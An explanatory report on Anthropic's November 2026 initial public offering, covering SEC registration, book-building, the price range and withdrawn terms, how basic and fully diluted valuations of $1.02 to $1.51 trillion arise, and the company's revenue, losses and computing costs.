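# Anthropic's November 2026 share offering and its valuation of up to $1.4 trillion

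## Anthropic and how a company goes public

On 10 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. Nolan reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) that the top of that range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the final price at $83, above the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began the next day on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, under the symbol ANT.

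Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chatbot and businesses build into their own work. Its products include Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud computing services. Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed the San Francisco company in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, are two of its seven co-founders.

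Before November, the company had raised its money privately. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of this under earlier commitments, including $5 billion from Amazon. The valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. The round lifted Anthropic's value above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

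Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation run it for the benefit of its stockholders. A PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose stated in its charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not rank these interests or set how much profit a company may give up for its purpose. Those decisions are left to the directors, most of whom are generally elected by a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic.

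### What a share is, and why a company sells shares to the public

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. People buy shares because the price may rise, because the company may pay out part of its earnings as dividends, or because they want a vote in its affairs, according to *Stocks*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC is the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and bonds. Each Class A share that Anthropic sold to the public carries one vote, but the founders together hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters put to stockholders.

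A company that sells new shares raises money it never has to repay, but its existing owners end up with a smaller fraction of the business. If a company has 900 shares and sells 100 new ones, the existing owners' stake falls from 100% to 90%. They are no poorer if the money raised is worth as much as the stake they gave up, so the price matters a lot to both them and the buyers. Ortutay and Condon reported that Anthropic told investors it could spend some of the proceeds on infrastructure and on buying other businesses and technology.

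Existing owners can also sell their shares in an IPO, and the money from those sales goes to them, not to the company. Anthropic's offering included some of these shares, but nearly all the shares on sale were new.

Anthropic had just raised $65 billion privately, so a shortage of private money is unlikely to be the whole reason for the listing. Part of the reason is that a listing opens the company to more investors. The May round went to about thirty named investors, nearly all of them investment firms or large technology companies, while anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share. A listing also gives founders, employees and early backers a public market where they can eventually sell their shares. Early investors often treat an IPO as a chance to cash out, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide to IPOs, although most existing holders agree not to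 sell for a set period afterwards, typically 180 days. In return for access to the public's money, the company must from then on publish quarterly and annual accounts.

### The SEC and the prospectus

To offer or sell shares in the United States, a company must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Private funding rounds rely on exemptions. For an IPO, the company normally files a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus, a document describing the business, its accounts, risks and management, and the terms of the sale. A company new to the market has no history of public reports, so investors often have no other source for this information. Anthropic's filing was 335 pages long.

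A company with less than $1.235 billion in revenue can generally qualify as an "emerging growth company", which may supply two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executive pay. Anthropic was far too big to qualify. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

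SEC staff check the registration statement for statements that conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, and for explanations that are seriously unclear or incomplete. They send the company comments, and the company revises the document in reply. Once the company has dealt with the comments, the SEC declares the registration "effective", and the sale can go ahead.

That declaration does not mean the SEC approves of the offering. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which carries out these reviews, does not judge the merits of a deal or whether it suits any investor, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). The staff could press Anthropic to explain a loss more clearly, but they could not object that $83 was too much to pay for a share. The review also does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate. The company and the others who prepared the document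 remain responsible for that. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime.

The SEC publishes the comment letters containing its staff's questions, but no sooner than 20 business days after it declares a registration effective. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

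### The underwriters and the roadshow

Underwriters are the investment banks that manage an IPO. They market the shares, collect orders, buy the shares from the company at slightly below the offer price, and resell them to investors at the offer price. They keep the difference, called the underwriting discount, as their fee. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks for Anthropic's offering.

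The banks rely mainly on the order book to find a price. It lists how many shares each client would like and at what price. These entries, called "indications of interest", are not binding. The banks recommend a price based on the order book and their own estimates of what the business is worth, and the company makes the final decision.

The interests of the company and its banks overlap only in part. A higher price brings the company more money and the banks a larger fee. But the banks also have to sell every share, often to clients they will do business with again, who are happiest when they buy cheaply and the price jumps on the first day. Such a jump suggests the company could have charged more. The SEC staff therefore describe the offer price as "a negotiated estimate" of a company's value, and warn that it may bear little relation to the later trading price.

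To fill the order book, the company's executives and bankers present the business to investors in a roadshow, traditionally by traveling from city to city to meet fund managers. Anthropic also made a version for the public, posting a founders' letter, instructions for taking part and an eleven-chapter video on its IPO website. The video covered subjects such as computing, safety research and the company's financial model, and included segments on the customers Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and AIG.

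Most shares in an IPO usually go to the banks' large clients, such as mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. Small investors more often buy at the market price after trading starts. In a popular offering, that price can be well above what those clients paid.

### From the draft of June to the first trade in November

Anthropic took the first formal step on 1 June, four days after it announced the $965 billion round, by confidentially submitting a draft registration statement to the SEC. This let the company work through the staff's comments without competitors seeing them, and it could have dropped the plan without making its accounts public. Anthropic said in a notice a few sentences long that the draft gave it "the option to go public" and that any sale would depend on the market. The notice gave neither a price nor a number of shares, so investors had nothing to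 study.

A company that uses this private review must make its registration statement and the earlier drafts public at least 15 days before any roadshow, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* confirms that the agency kept this requirement when it relaxed other parts of the procedure in 2025. The gap is meant to give investors time to read the registration statement before the sales campaign reaches them.

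The waiting period began on 26 October, when Anthropic (2026) filed its S-1 publicly. Investors, journalists and rivals could now read the company's accounts, its list of risks and its unusual system of control. The price range and the number of shares were still blank.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The amendment still gave no price range, but it added results for July to September, which showed slower growth and an operating loss. Prospective buyers could therefore see the weaker quarter before anyone asked them to name a price.

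Anthropic first gave the price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It started its roadshow the same day, 15 days after the public filing, which was the earliest the SEC's condition allowed. The banks could now ask clients how many shares they wanted at prices in that range. They could not close a sale, because the law forbids a company to sell shares or accept offers for them before the registration takes effect. The prospectus was also preliminary, and Anthropic could still change the terms.

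Such amendments can change more than the price. In this one, Nolan found a newer sales figure and a new statement about how close Anthropic believed it was to AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The prospectus also grew between versions, with the section on risks beginning on page 26 in the October filing and on page 30 three weeks later. The SEC staff advise investors to check that they have the latest version of a prospectus.

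That last version was Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 17 November. Its cover says that Nasdaq had approved the listing, for which Anthropic had previously only applied. The price range and the number of shares were unchanged, with a top price of $78 and 825 million shares on offer.

Both figures changed a day later, on 18 November, when the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic set the price at $83 for the larger number of shares. Anthropic could enlarge the sale so late because SEC rules let a company register additional shares for the same offering with a short filing that takes effect on submission. Once the registration was effective and the price was set, the banks could turn indications of interest into sales.

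Trading opened on Nasdaq on 19 November, and from then on buyers and sellers set the price. The money from the offering arrived the next day, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed.

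## The price range of 10 November and the shares on offer

On the cover of its 10 November prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "currently estimated" the price would be between $70 and $78 per share. The range gave investors a starting point for their orders, and those orders largely determined the final price.

### How a range becomes a price

Bankers call this process book-building, and it begins before there is a price range. The banks estimate what the business is worth and ask large investors what they might pay. They then propose a range, which the company publishes in the prospectus. Shortly before Anthropic's range came out, potential investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

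During the roadshow, clients place their orders. Some ask for a number of shares at whatever price the company sets, while others name the highest price they would pay. The banks add up the orders to see how many shares they could sell at each price.

Suppose a company wants to sell 100 shares at $10 to $12. A pension fund asks for 70 shares at up to $12, a mutual fund for 40 at up to $11, and a hedge fund for 60 at up to $10. At $12 only the pension fund buys, leaving 30 shares unsold. At $11 the mutual fund's order brings the total to 110, enough to sell the whole offering. At $10 the hedge fund's order brings it to 170. Of these three prices, $11 is the highest at which the company can sell everything.

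The banks may still recommend less than $11. With orders for 110 shares and only 100 on offer, they would be left with unsold shares if either buyer dropped out. They also like some clients to receive fewer shares than they asked for, because those clients may buy more once trading opens. The order book can also overstate demand, because clients who expect to get only part of their order often ask for more than they want.

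Once the company and the banks agree on a price, every buyer in the offering pays it, whatever limit they named. The banks and the company also decide how many shares each client gets. The banks commit their own money only at this stage. The lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, each agreed to buy 200.9 million shares, according to Bercea's summary of the final prospectus in *Anthropic IPO*, a guide on a consumer finance website. Together, the two banks agreed to buy about 41% of the enlarged offering.

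By 17 November, the day before pricing, Anthropic was guiding investors toward a price at the top of its published range or higher, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (2026). Bloomberg put the guidance at $78 or more, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Guidance Reaches $78 or More as Filed Range Holds* (2026). A company can publish a higher range when orders are strong, but Anthropic kept the old range in the amendment it filed on 17 November.

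The range therefore committed Anthropic to very little, since the company could still price outside it or call off the sale. But Anthropic was legally responsible for the prospectus, so it could not make up a range to attract attention. It also had a practical reason not to set the range too high, because investors see a price below the range as a sign of weak demand.

Companies have a reason to set a low initial price range. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than expected "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO", as quoted in Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The final price of $83 fits this account, but it does not prove that Anthropic set the range low on purpose. The banks could have underestimated demand.

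### The terms and the sums

Anthropic proposed to sell 801,351,354 new shares, and existing stockholders offered another 23,648,646, for a total of 825 million. These stockholders were the company's seven co-founders, each set to make $250 million, according to *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (Deutscher, 2026).

The seven founders seem to have settled on $250 million each and worked out the number of shares from that. Dividing $250 million by $74, the middle of the range, gives 3,378,378 whole shares, and seven times that is exactly the 23,648,646 shares the founders offered. Each founder would receive between about $236 million, at $70 a share, and $264 million, at $78, depending on the final price.

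The banks also had 30 days to buy up to 123,750,000 more shares (15% of the 825 million) from Anthropic. The table shows what each part of the offering was worth at the two ends of the range, before the banks' fee.

| | Shares | At $70 | At $78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares from Anthropic | 801,351,354 | $56.09 billion | $62.51 billion |
| Co-founders' shares | 23,648,646 | $1.66 billion | $1.84 billion |
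| Offering without the option | 825,000,000 | $57.75 billion | $64.35 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 123,750,000 | $8.66 billion | $9.65 billion |
| Offering with the full option | 948,750,000 | $66.41 billion | $74.00 billion |

News reports generally gave the size of the offering as $64.4 billion, which is the total at $78 a share, excluding the banks' option. About $62.5 billion of that would go to Anthropic and the rest to the co-founders. The option covered only new shares, so if the banks used it in full at $78, Anthropic's proceeds would rise to about $72.2 billion. Some reports gave a total of $90.4 billion because they included the $26 billion of non-voting stock that seven suppliers had agreed to buy at the offer price.

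The underwriters' option can enlarge the sale. It also lets the banks sell more shares than they have bought and decide later where to get the rest. On the terms of 10 November, they could have sold 948.75 million shares to clients while buying only 825 million from Anthropic and the founders, which would have left them owing clients 123.75 million.

If the market price rose above the offer price, the banks would use the option to buy the missing shares from Anthropic at the offer price, less their discount. If the market price fell, they could buy the shares for less on the exchange, which would help support the price. In that case, Anthropic might get none of the extra money. When the sale closed, Anthropic announced that the banks had used the whole option, which had grown with the offering to 147 million shares.

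### The terms that Anthropic withdrew

Late on Monday, 9 November, Anthropic sent its banks a copy of the filing that showed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, for as much as $69.3 billion. It then emailed them again to say that the pricing details were inaccurate and that it would share an updated filing later. Reuters saw the emails and reported the episode, and Business Standard summarized its account. On Tuesday, Anthropic filed with the SEC to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

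Parekh (2026) compared the two versions in *AI*, a technology newsletter post. The filed version had about 42 million fewer shares and a top price $2 lower, which together reduced the most the offering could raise by about $5 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from the smaller number of shares. The bottom of the range, $70, and the suppliers' $26 billion did not change.

Anthropic did not say which details were wrong or how they got into the document. Parekh reported one theory from Wall Street that, on the original numbers, the offering looked likely to break the IPO fundraising record that the rocket and AI company SpaceX set in June, and that something went wrong in the communications.

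The figures give this theory some support, but only if the underwriters' option is included. Dina put SpaceX's offering at $75 billion, and the withdrawn terms would have raised less than that without the option. With a 15% option, the withdrawn terms would have raised about $79.7 billion and the filed terms at most $74.0 billion. This may not be a fair comparison, because the $75 billion may leave out SpaceX's own option. If Anthropic did want to stay below the record, it had changed its mind nine days later, when it sold $81.3 billion of shares before any option.

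Parekh attributed the difference between the two sets of terms to haggling by investors. Investors had been pressing for a lower valuation, and some had told Reuters that $1.5 trillion was too much. But a company giving in to that pressure might be expected to lower the bottom of its range as well as the top. Someone at Anthropic may instead have sent out an old draft by mistake, which would fit what the company told its banks. No public evidence settles the question. The confusion probably did investors little harm, because the roadshow had not started and the banks were not yet taking orders on either set of terms.

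### The share for small investors

Anthropic expected retail investors (individuals investing their own money) to receive up to 20% of the offering. The exact amount would depend on demand, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). Retail investors usually receive 5% to 10% of an offering, according to CNBC figures cited by Parekh. Under the 10 November terms, 20% of the offering was 165 million shares, worth about $12.9 billion at the top of the price range.

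The plan developed over two weeks. In its October filing, Anthropic said only that the banks might set aside shares for customers of their online brokerages. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering reserving 15% to 20% of the shares for individuals and that JPMorgan would lead the retail offering in the United States. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) compared this with SpaceX, which first planned to set aside 30% for small investors and ended up at about 20%.

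A large retail share can help a company get a higher price. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Business Insider that individuals' money is "less sensitive to price", so the banks can charge more than institutions alone would support. In the earlier example, the three funds' orders allowed a price of $11. If small investors also order 30 shares at any price, the orders at $12 rise from 70 to 100, and the company can sell everything at that price.

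Small investors got less than the maximum. The final prospectus put their allocation at less than 20%, according to Bercea. A brief, unsourced item from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026), put it at about 15%. If that is right, institutions and other large buyers took about 85% of the shares at the same $83. Individuals' orders may have helped to lift the price, but they are very unlikely to have been the main reason it went above the range.

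Individuals in the United States could order shares at the offer price through brokers including Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood and SoFi. Anthropic warned on its IPO website that nobody was guaranteed any of the shares they requested. It also offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some countries of the European Economic Area, although the shares trade only on Nasdaq.

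Bercea found no "directed share program" in the final prospectus. Such a program reserves part of an IPO for people the company chooses, often employees, customers or friends of its executives. But Dina reported from the 10 November filing that board members and entities related to them were set to buy up to $303 million of shares. At $78 a share, that would be less than 0.5% of the offering.

### What the money is for

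Anthropic told investors that it would use its proceeds for operating expenses, computing infrastructure and hiring, and that it wanted more financial flexibility, according to EconoTimes. It might also buy other businesses. These purposes cover most of what an AI company spends money on, so management had wide discretion, and buyers of the shares were trusting its judgment more than backing a particular project.

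Anthropic is likely to spend a large part of the proceeds on computing. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2.1 billion a month. At that rate, the $62.5 billion it stood to receive at the top of the range would cover about two and a half years of these expenses, or less if they kept rising.

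## From share price to valuation: why both $1.02 trillion and $1.41 trillion were reported

Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November gave a price range and a number of shares. Neither its cover nor its summary of the offering stated the company's value, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Journalists calculated it by multiplying price by number of shares, and by midday their headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a research newsletter post. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion.

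Everyone used the same price range of $70 to $78 a share. Their valuations differed because they counted different numbers of shares and picked different prices within that range.

### What the two valuations count

Basic market value is the share price times the number of shares outstanding, meaning shares the company has issued and someone now holds. Anthropic expected to have 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering. They would be worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 each and about $916 billion at $70.

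According to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, that count includes the shares Anthropic was about to sell to the public and the stock its suppliers were about to buy. The $1.02 trillion is therefore a post-money figure. The count also includes Class N stock, which does not trade on Nasdaq and generally has no votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares have the same rights as Class A shares except on voting and conversion, so it makes sense to value them at the same price.

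Fully diluted valuation is the share price multiplied by the shares outstanding plus those the company may have to issue under promises it has already made. It is called "diluted" because issuing those shares would shrink existing owners' stakes. Anthropic had promised shares to its employees, and Amazon held notes, a form of debt, that can turn into shares. On 10 November, the total was about 18 billion shares, which gives a valuation of about $1.41 trillion at $78 a share and $1.26 trillion at $70.

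The table shows the results for three prices in the range. The middle row is a partial count by Bot Mutiny, which added employees' options and stock awards but not Amazon's notes.

| Shares counted | At $70 | At $74 | At $78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding (13.09 billion) | $916 billion | $968 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| Outstanding plus employees' awards (15.93 billion) | $1.12 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
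| Fully diluted (about 18 billion) | $1.26 trillion | $1.33 trillion | $1.41 trillion |

The lowest headline figure, $968 billion, is the basic market value at the middle of the price range. ABC News's figure of $1.3 trillion is consistent with the fully diluted valuation at the same price, although the outlet did not say which shares it counted. The Associated Press also estimated roughly $1.3 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026).

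Using the fully diluted share count instead of the basic one raises the valuation by about 38%, whereas moving from the bottom of the price range to the top raises it by only 11%.

### The five billion shares in between

Anthropic's final prospectus, filed on 19 November, lists the further shares it could have to issue. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds these to the shares already outstanding, for a total of 18,137,587,875. At the final price of $83, they would be worth about $1.51 trillion, which explains headlines such as *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share, giving it a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Oreskovic, 2026).

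The number of shares outstanding had also changed since 10 November. There were now 13,219,642,276 shares, worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 each. Anthropic sold 155 million more new shares than it had first proposed, but the suppliers bought about 38 million fewer at $83 than they would have at $74, because they had committed a fixed $26 billion.

The fully diluted count is about 4.92 billion shares larger than the basic count. The next table breaks down that difference in rounded figures. Its last item is the remainder after subtracting the others from the total.

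| | Shares | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares outstanding | 13.22 billion | $1,097 billion |
| Employees' options, after adjusting for what they pay | 1.71 billion | $142 billion |
| Employees' unvested stock awards | 1.03 billion | $85 billion |
| Amazon's remaining notes | 1.55 billion | $128 billion |
| Donation match, shares held back from acquisitions and any other items | 0.63 billion | $52 billion |
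| Fully diluted total | 18.14 billion | $1,505 billion |

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Anthropic had granted options on 1,774,342,693 shares at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

The stock awards are restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees free shares once they have worked at the company for an agreed time. An award "vests" when the employee has met that condition. On 19 November, awards for 1,026,660,010 shares had not yet vested.

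Amazon's notes could add about 1.55 billion shares. Amazon converted some of its notes at the time of the offering, and the basic count already includes those shares.

The donation match is Anthropic's promise to contribute its own stock when employees give theirs to charity. The total includes only the vested part of the match. The shares held back from acquisitions are part of the price of companies Anthropic has bought. A buyer that pays in stock often withholds some of it for a while in case the sellers do not meet the terms of the deal.

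Employees' stock options and restricted stock make up only about 56% of the extra shares in the higher valuation, and Amazon's notes make up nearly a third. Parekh and Inquisitr explained the gap by citing only the employee awards. Adding just those awards to the basic share count gives $1.24 trillion at $78 a share, about $160 billion less than the figure in the headlines.

Both counts rose again when the banks bought their extra 147 million shares. That brought the shares outstanding to 13,366,642,276, worth about $1.11 trillion at the offer price. Adding the same 147 million to the fully diluted count gives about 18.28 billion shares, or $1.52 trillion.

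### How analysts count options

Employees must pay to exercise their options, so counting every option as a full share would overstate the options' value. Analysts correct for this with the treasury stock method. They assume that everyone exercises their options and that the company spends the money on buying back shares at the market price. They then add only the remaining shares to the share count.

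Suppose employees hold 100 options with a strike price of $10, and the share price is $78. To exercise all the options, the employees pay the company $1,000 and receive 100 new shares. The company can use that $1,000 to buy back 12.8 shares at $78, so the options add a net 87.2 shares to the count. Those shares are worth $6,800, which equals the employees' gain from paying $10 each for 100 shares worth $78.

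The number of shares the options add depends on the share price. At $100 a share, the same $1,000 would buy back only 10 shares, so the options would add 90. At $9 a share, nobody would pay $10 to exercise an option, so the options would add none. A company's fully diluted share count can therefore grow when its share price rises, even if it grants no more shares or options.

The correction is small for Anthropic because the average exercise price of $2.91 is far below the offer price of $83. Exercising all the options would bring in about $5.2 billion, enough to buy back about 62 million shares at the offer price. The 1.77 billion shares under option would therefore add a net 1.71 billion shares. If the average exercise price had been $60, the options would have added only about 0.49 billion.

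The buyback is a hypothetical step that the method uses to convert options into an equivalent number of free shares.

### The shares in the Public Benefit Fund

Of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding at the final price, 846,840,960 are in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, held by a wholly owned subsidiary of the company. Cape Fear Advisors reported that the final prospectus describes these shares as "legally outstanding" but "not considered outstanding for accounting purposes".

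The shares legally exist and have an owner, but accountants treat a company and its subsidiaries as a single business, and a business cannot have a claim on itself. A person who writes themselves a $100 IOU is no richer. Accountants therefore leave out the fund's shares, which lowers the share count to 12,372,801,316 and the market value, at $83 a share, to about $1.03 trillion.

The two versions of basic market value differ by about $70 billion. While the subsidiary keeps the shares, no outsider has a claim on that part of the company, so the smaller count better reflects what outside investors own. If the subsidiary gives the shares to charities, the charities will own part of Anthropic and everyone else's stake will shrink. A sale would also shrink those stakes, but the fund would receive cash. The fund's name suggests that Anthropic intends to part with the shares eventually, which is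 a reason for a long-term investor to include them.

### Promised shares that may never exist

The fully diluted count includes shares that Anthropic may never issue. Employees who resign before their awards vest normally lose them. If a tenth of the unvested awards lapsed, the count would fall by only about 0.6%, or 103 million shares, worth $8.5 billion at $83 each.

New awards could easily exceed such losses. Bot Mutiny found in the 10 November filing that Anthropic had granted awards for another 47 million shares since the end of September. Despite its name, the fully diluted count is not an upper limit, because it leaves out shares that the company has not yet promised to anyone.

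Amazon's notes make a bigger difference. Amazon can convert the remaining notes only within a cap on its ownership, and Anthropic would repay any left at maturity in cash. Without the shares from those notes, the fully diluted share count at the final price would be 16.59 billion and the valuation $1.38 trillion instead of $1.51 trillion.

But if Amazon does not receive shares, Anthropic still owes it money, so an analyst who leaves the notes out of the share count should treat them as debt when valuing the company's equity. Counting them as neither would overstate the equity's value. For now, counting the notes as shares is more realistic, because they convert at about $3.37 a share and Amazon has a strong reason to convert them.

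### Comparisons that mix the counts

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) described Anthropic's $1.02 trillion valuation as below the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that investors had earlier discussed. That comparison is fair only if the investors were also discussing basic market value. If they meant the fully diluted valuation, Anthropic's range of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion was mostly above what they had discussed.

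The same problem affects comparisons with Anthropic's private funding round in May, which valued it at $965 billion. Investors in private rounds normally use a fully diluted count. If they did so here, the top of the November range was about 46% above the May valuation. The $1.02 trillion figure would make the increase look like only 6%. Nearly $90 billion of the larger increase was new money that the public and the suppliers were about to invest.

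*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) seems to have used both counts in describing the first day of trading. It reports that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and then "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", a fall of more than a third. The share price fell only 13% between its opening at $111.50 and its close at $97.17.

The $2 trillion figure fits the fully diluted share count. The share price would have had to reach about $151 to give that valuation on the basic count. The $1.27 trillion figure matches the closing price times the 13.09 billion shares in the 10 November filing, a count that was already out of date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the same closing price, a figure that also fits the fully diluted count.

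The market values that financial websites list for companies usually count only shares outstanding. For a large, long-established company, the fully diluted figure is often just a few percent higher, because its options and awards are small compared with its size. Anthropic's fully diluted valuation is more than a third higher than its basic one, so comparing the diluted figure with another company's basic market value makes Anthropic look much larger than a like-for-like comparison would. The same mistake can distort comparisons of valuations as multiples of revenue.

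### Which count to use

The basic count is the right one for calculating the value of today's existing shares, or the fraction of them that someone owns. At the final price, a fund with 132 million shares would own about 1% of the shares outstanding. The accounting count, which leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, is a better match for figures from the company's accounts, such as its loss per share.

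The fully diluted count is better for judging the price of the whole business, because someone who bought all of Anthropic at $83 a share would also have to settle the claims of its employees and Amazon. The total would be about $1.51 trillion before the banks used their option.

The larger share count is also safer for investors who plan to keep their shares for years. If Anthropic one day earns a profit of $100 billion a year, that would be $7.56 a share with 13.22 billion shares, but only $5.51 with 18.14 billion. An investor who expected $7.56 would overestimate their part of the profit by more than a third if Anthropic issued all the promised shares.

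## Revenue, losses and computing commitments in the prospectus

Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A non-cash accounting charge made up more than 90% of the loss, and the company's everyday business nearly broke even. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $900 billion in future years, nearly all of it on computing.

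### Five ways to measure the business

Revenue is what a company earns from customers for services it supplied during a period. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computers and salaries. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes the cost of paying employees in shares and donating shares to charity. Net profit also counts all other gains and costs, including interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's debts. Operating cash flow is the cash the company received from its operations minus the cash it spent on them.

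The figures in the table come from the filings, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. A few entries are sums or differences of those figures. The 2026 results are unaudited.

| $ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
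| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | 8.95 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| Operating profit | −0.69 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 1.62 | 2.46 | 4.08 |
| Charge for revaluing notes and similar instruments | −72.39 | −21.94 | −94.32 |
| Net profit | −80.75 | −23.29 | −104.04 |
| Operating cash flow | 3.93 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Anthropic's operations lost $1.26 billion over the nine months but brought in $6.6 billion in cash. Much of the gap comes from shares given as pay and gifts, which count as costs but use no cash. Timing probably explains some of the rest, since a fast-growing company may collect money from customers before it pays its suppliers.

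Operating cash flow excludes spending on equipment and buildings. Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on these in the first half, because it rents most of its computers. That spending is likely to rise a lot, because Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some data centers itself.

### Revenue and run-rate revenue

Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. It grew 47% from the second quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identified this smaller increase a week before the results came out. It could be calculated from the October filing, which described third-quarter revenue as 86 times that of late 2024.

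Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Revenue would have grown 52% without them, so they explain little of the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put more weight on competition, writing that users disliked several Claude releases while a rival model from OpenAI impressed them. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

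On 10 November, Anthropic added a more recent figure, run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October. Run-rate revenue is sales from a recent short period scaled up to a year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. A business with $100 of usage charges in 28 days and $50 of monthly subscriptions would have run-rate revenue of about $1,900 from $150 in sales.

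Anthropic cautioned that the figure is not a forecast and relies on internal data that no outsider has verified. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and customers can cut usage much faster than they can leave a long contract.

The October figure suggests that sales kept growing after the summer. It was 19% higher than the third-quarter pace, which was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, called the rise a "startling one-month surge", but also noted the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply. If sales stayed at the October level through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion. Matching the third quarter's 47% growth would take about $25 billion, or an average run rate of $100 billion.

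Anthropic's revenue accounting also makes the business look somewhat larger. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces "gross". If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense. Under net accounting, it would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but it would be misleading to compare Anthropic's revenue with that of a company that books such sales net.

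### Who the customers are

More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier. These larger customers supplied 74% of revenue over those 12 months, according to Sacra, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

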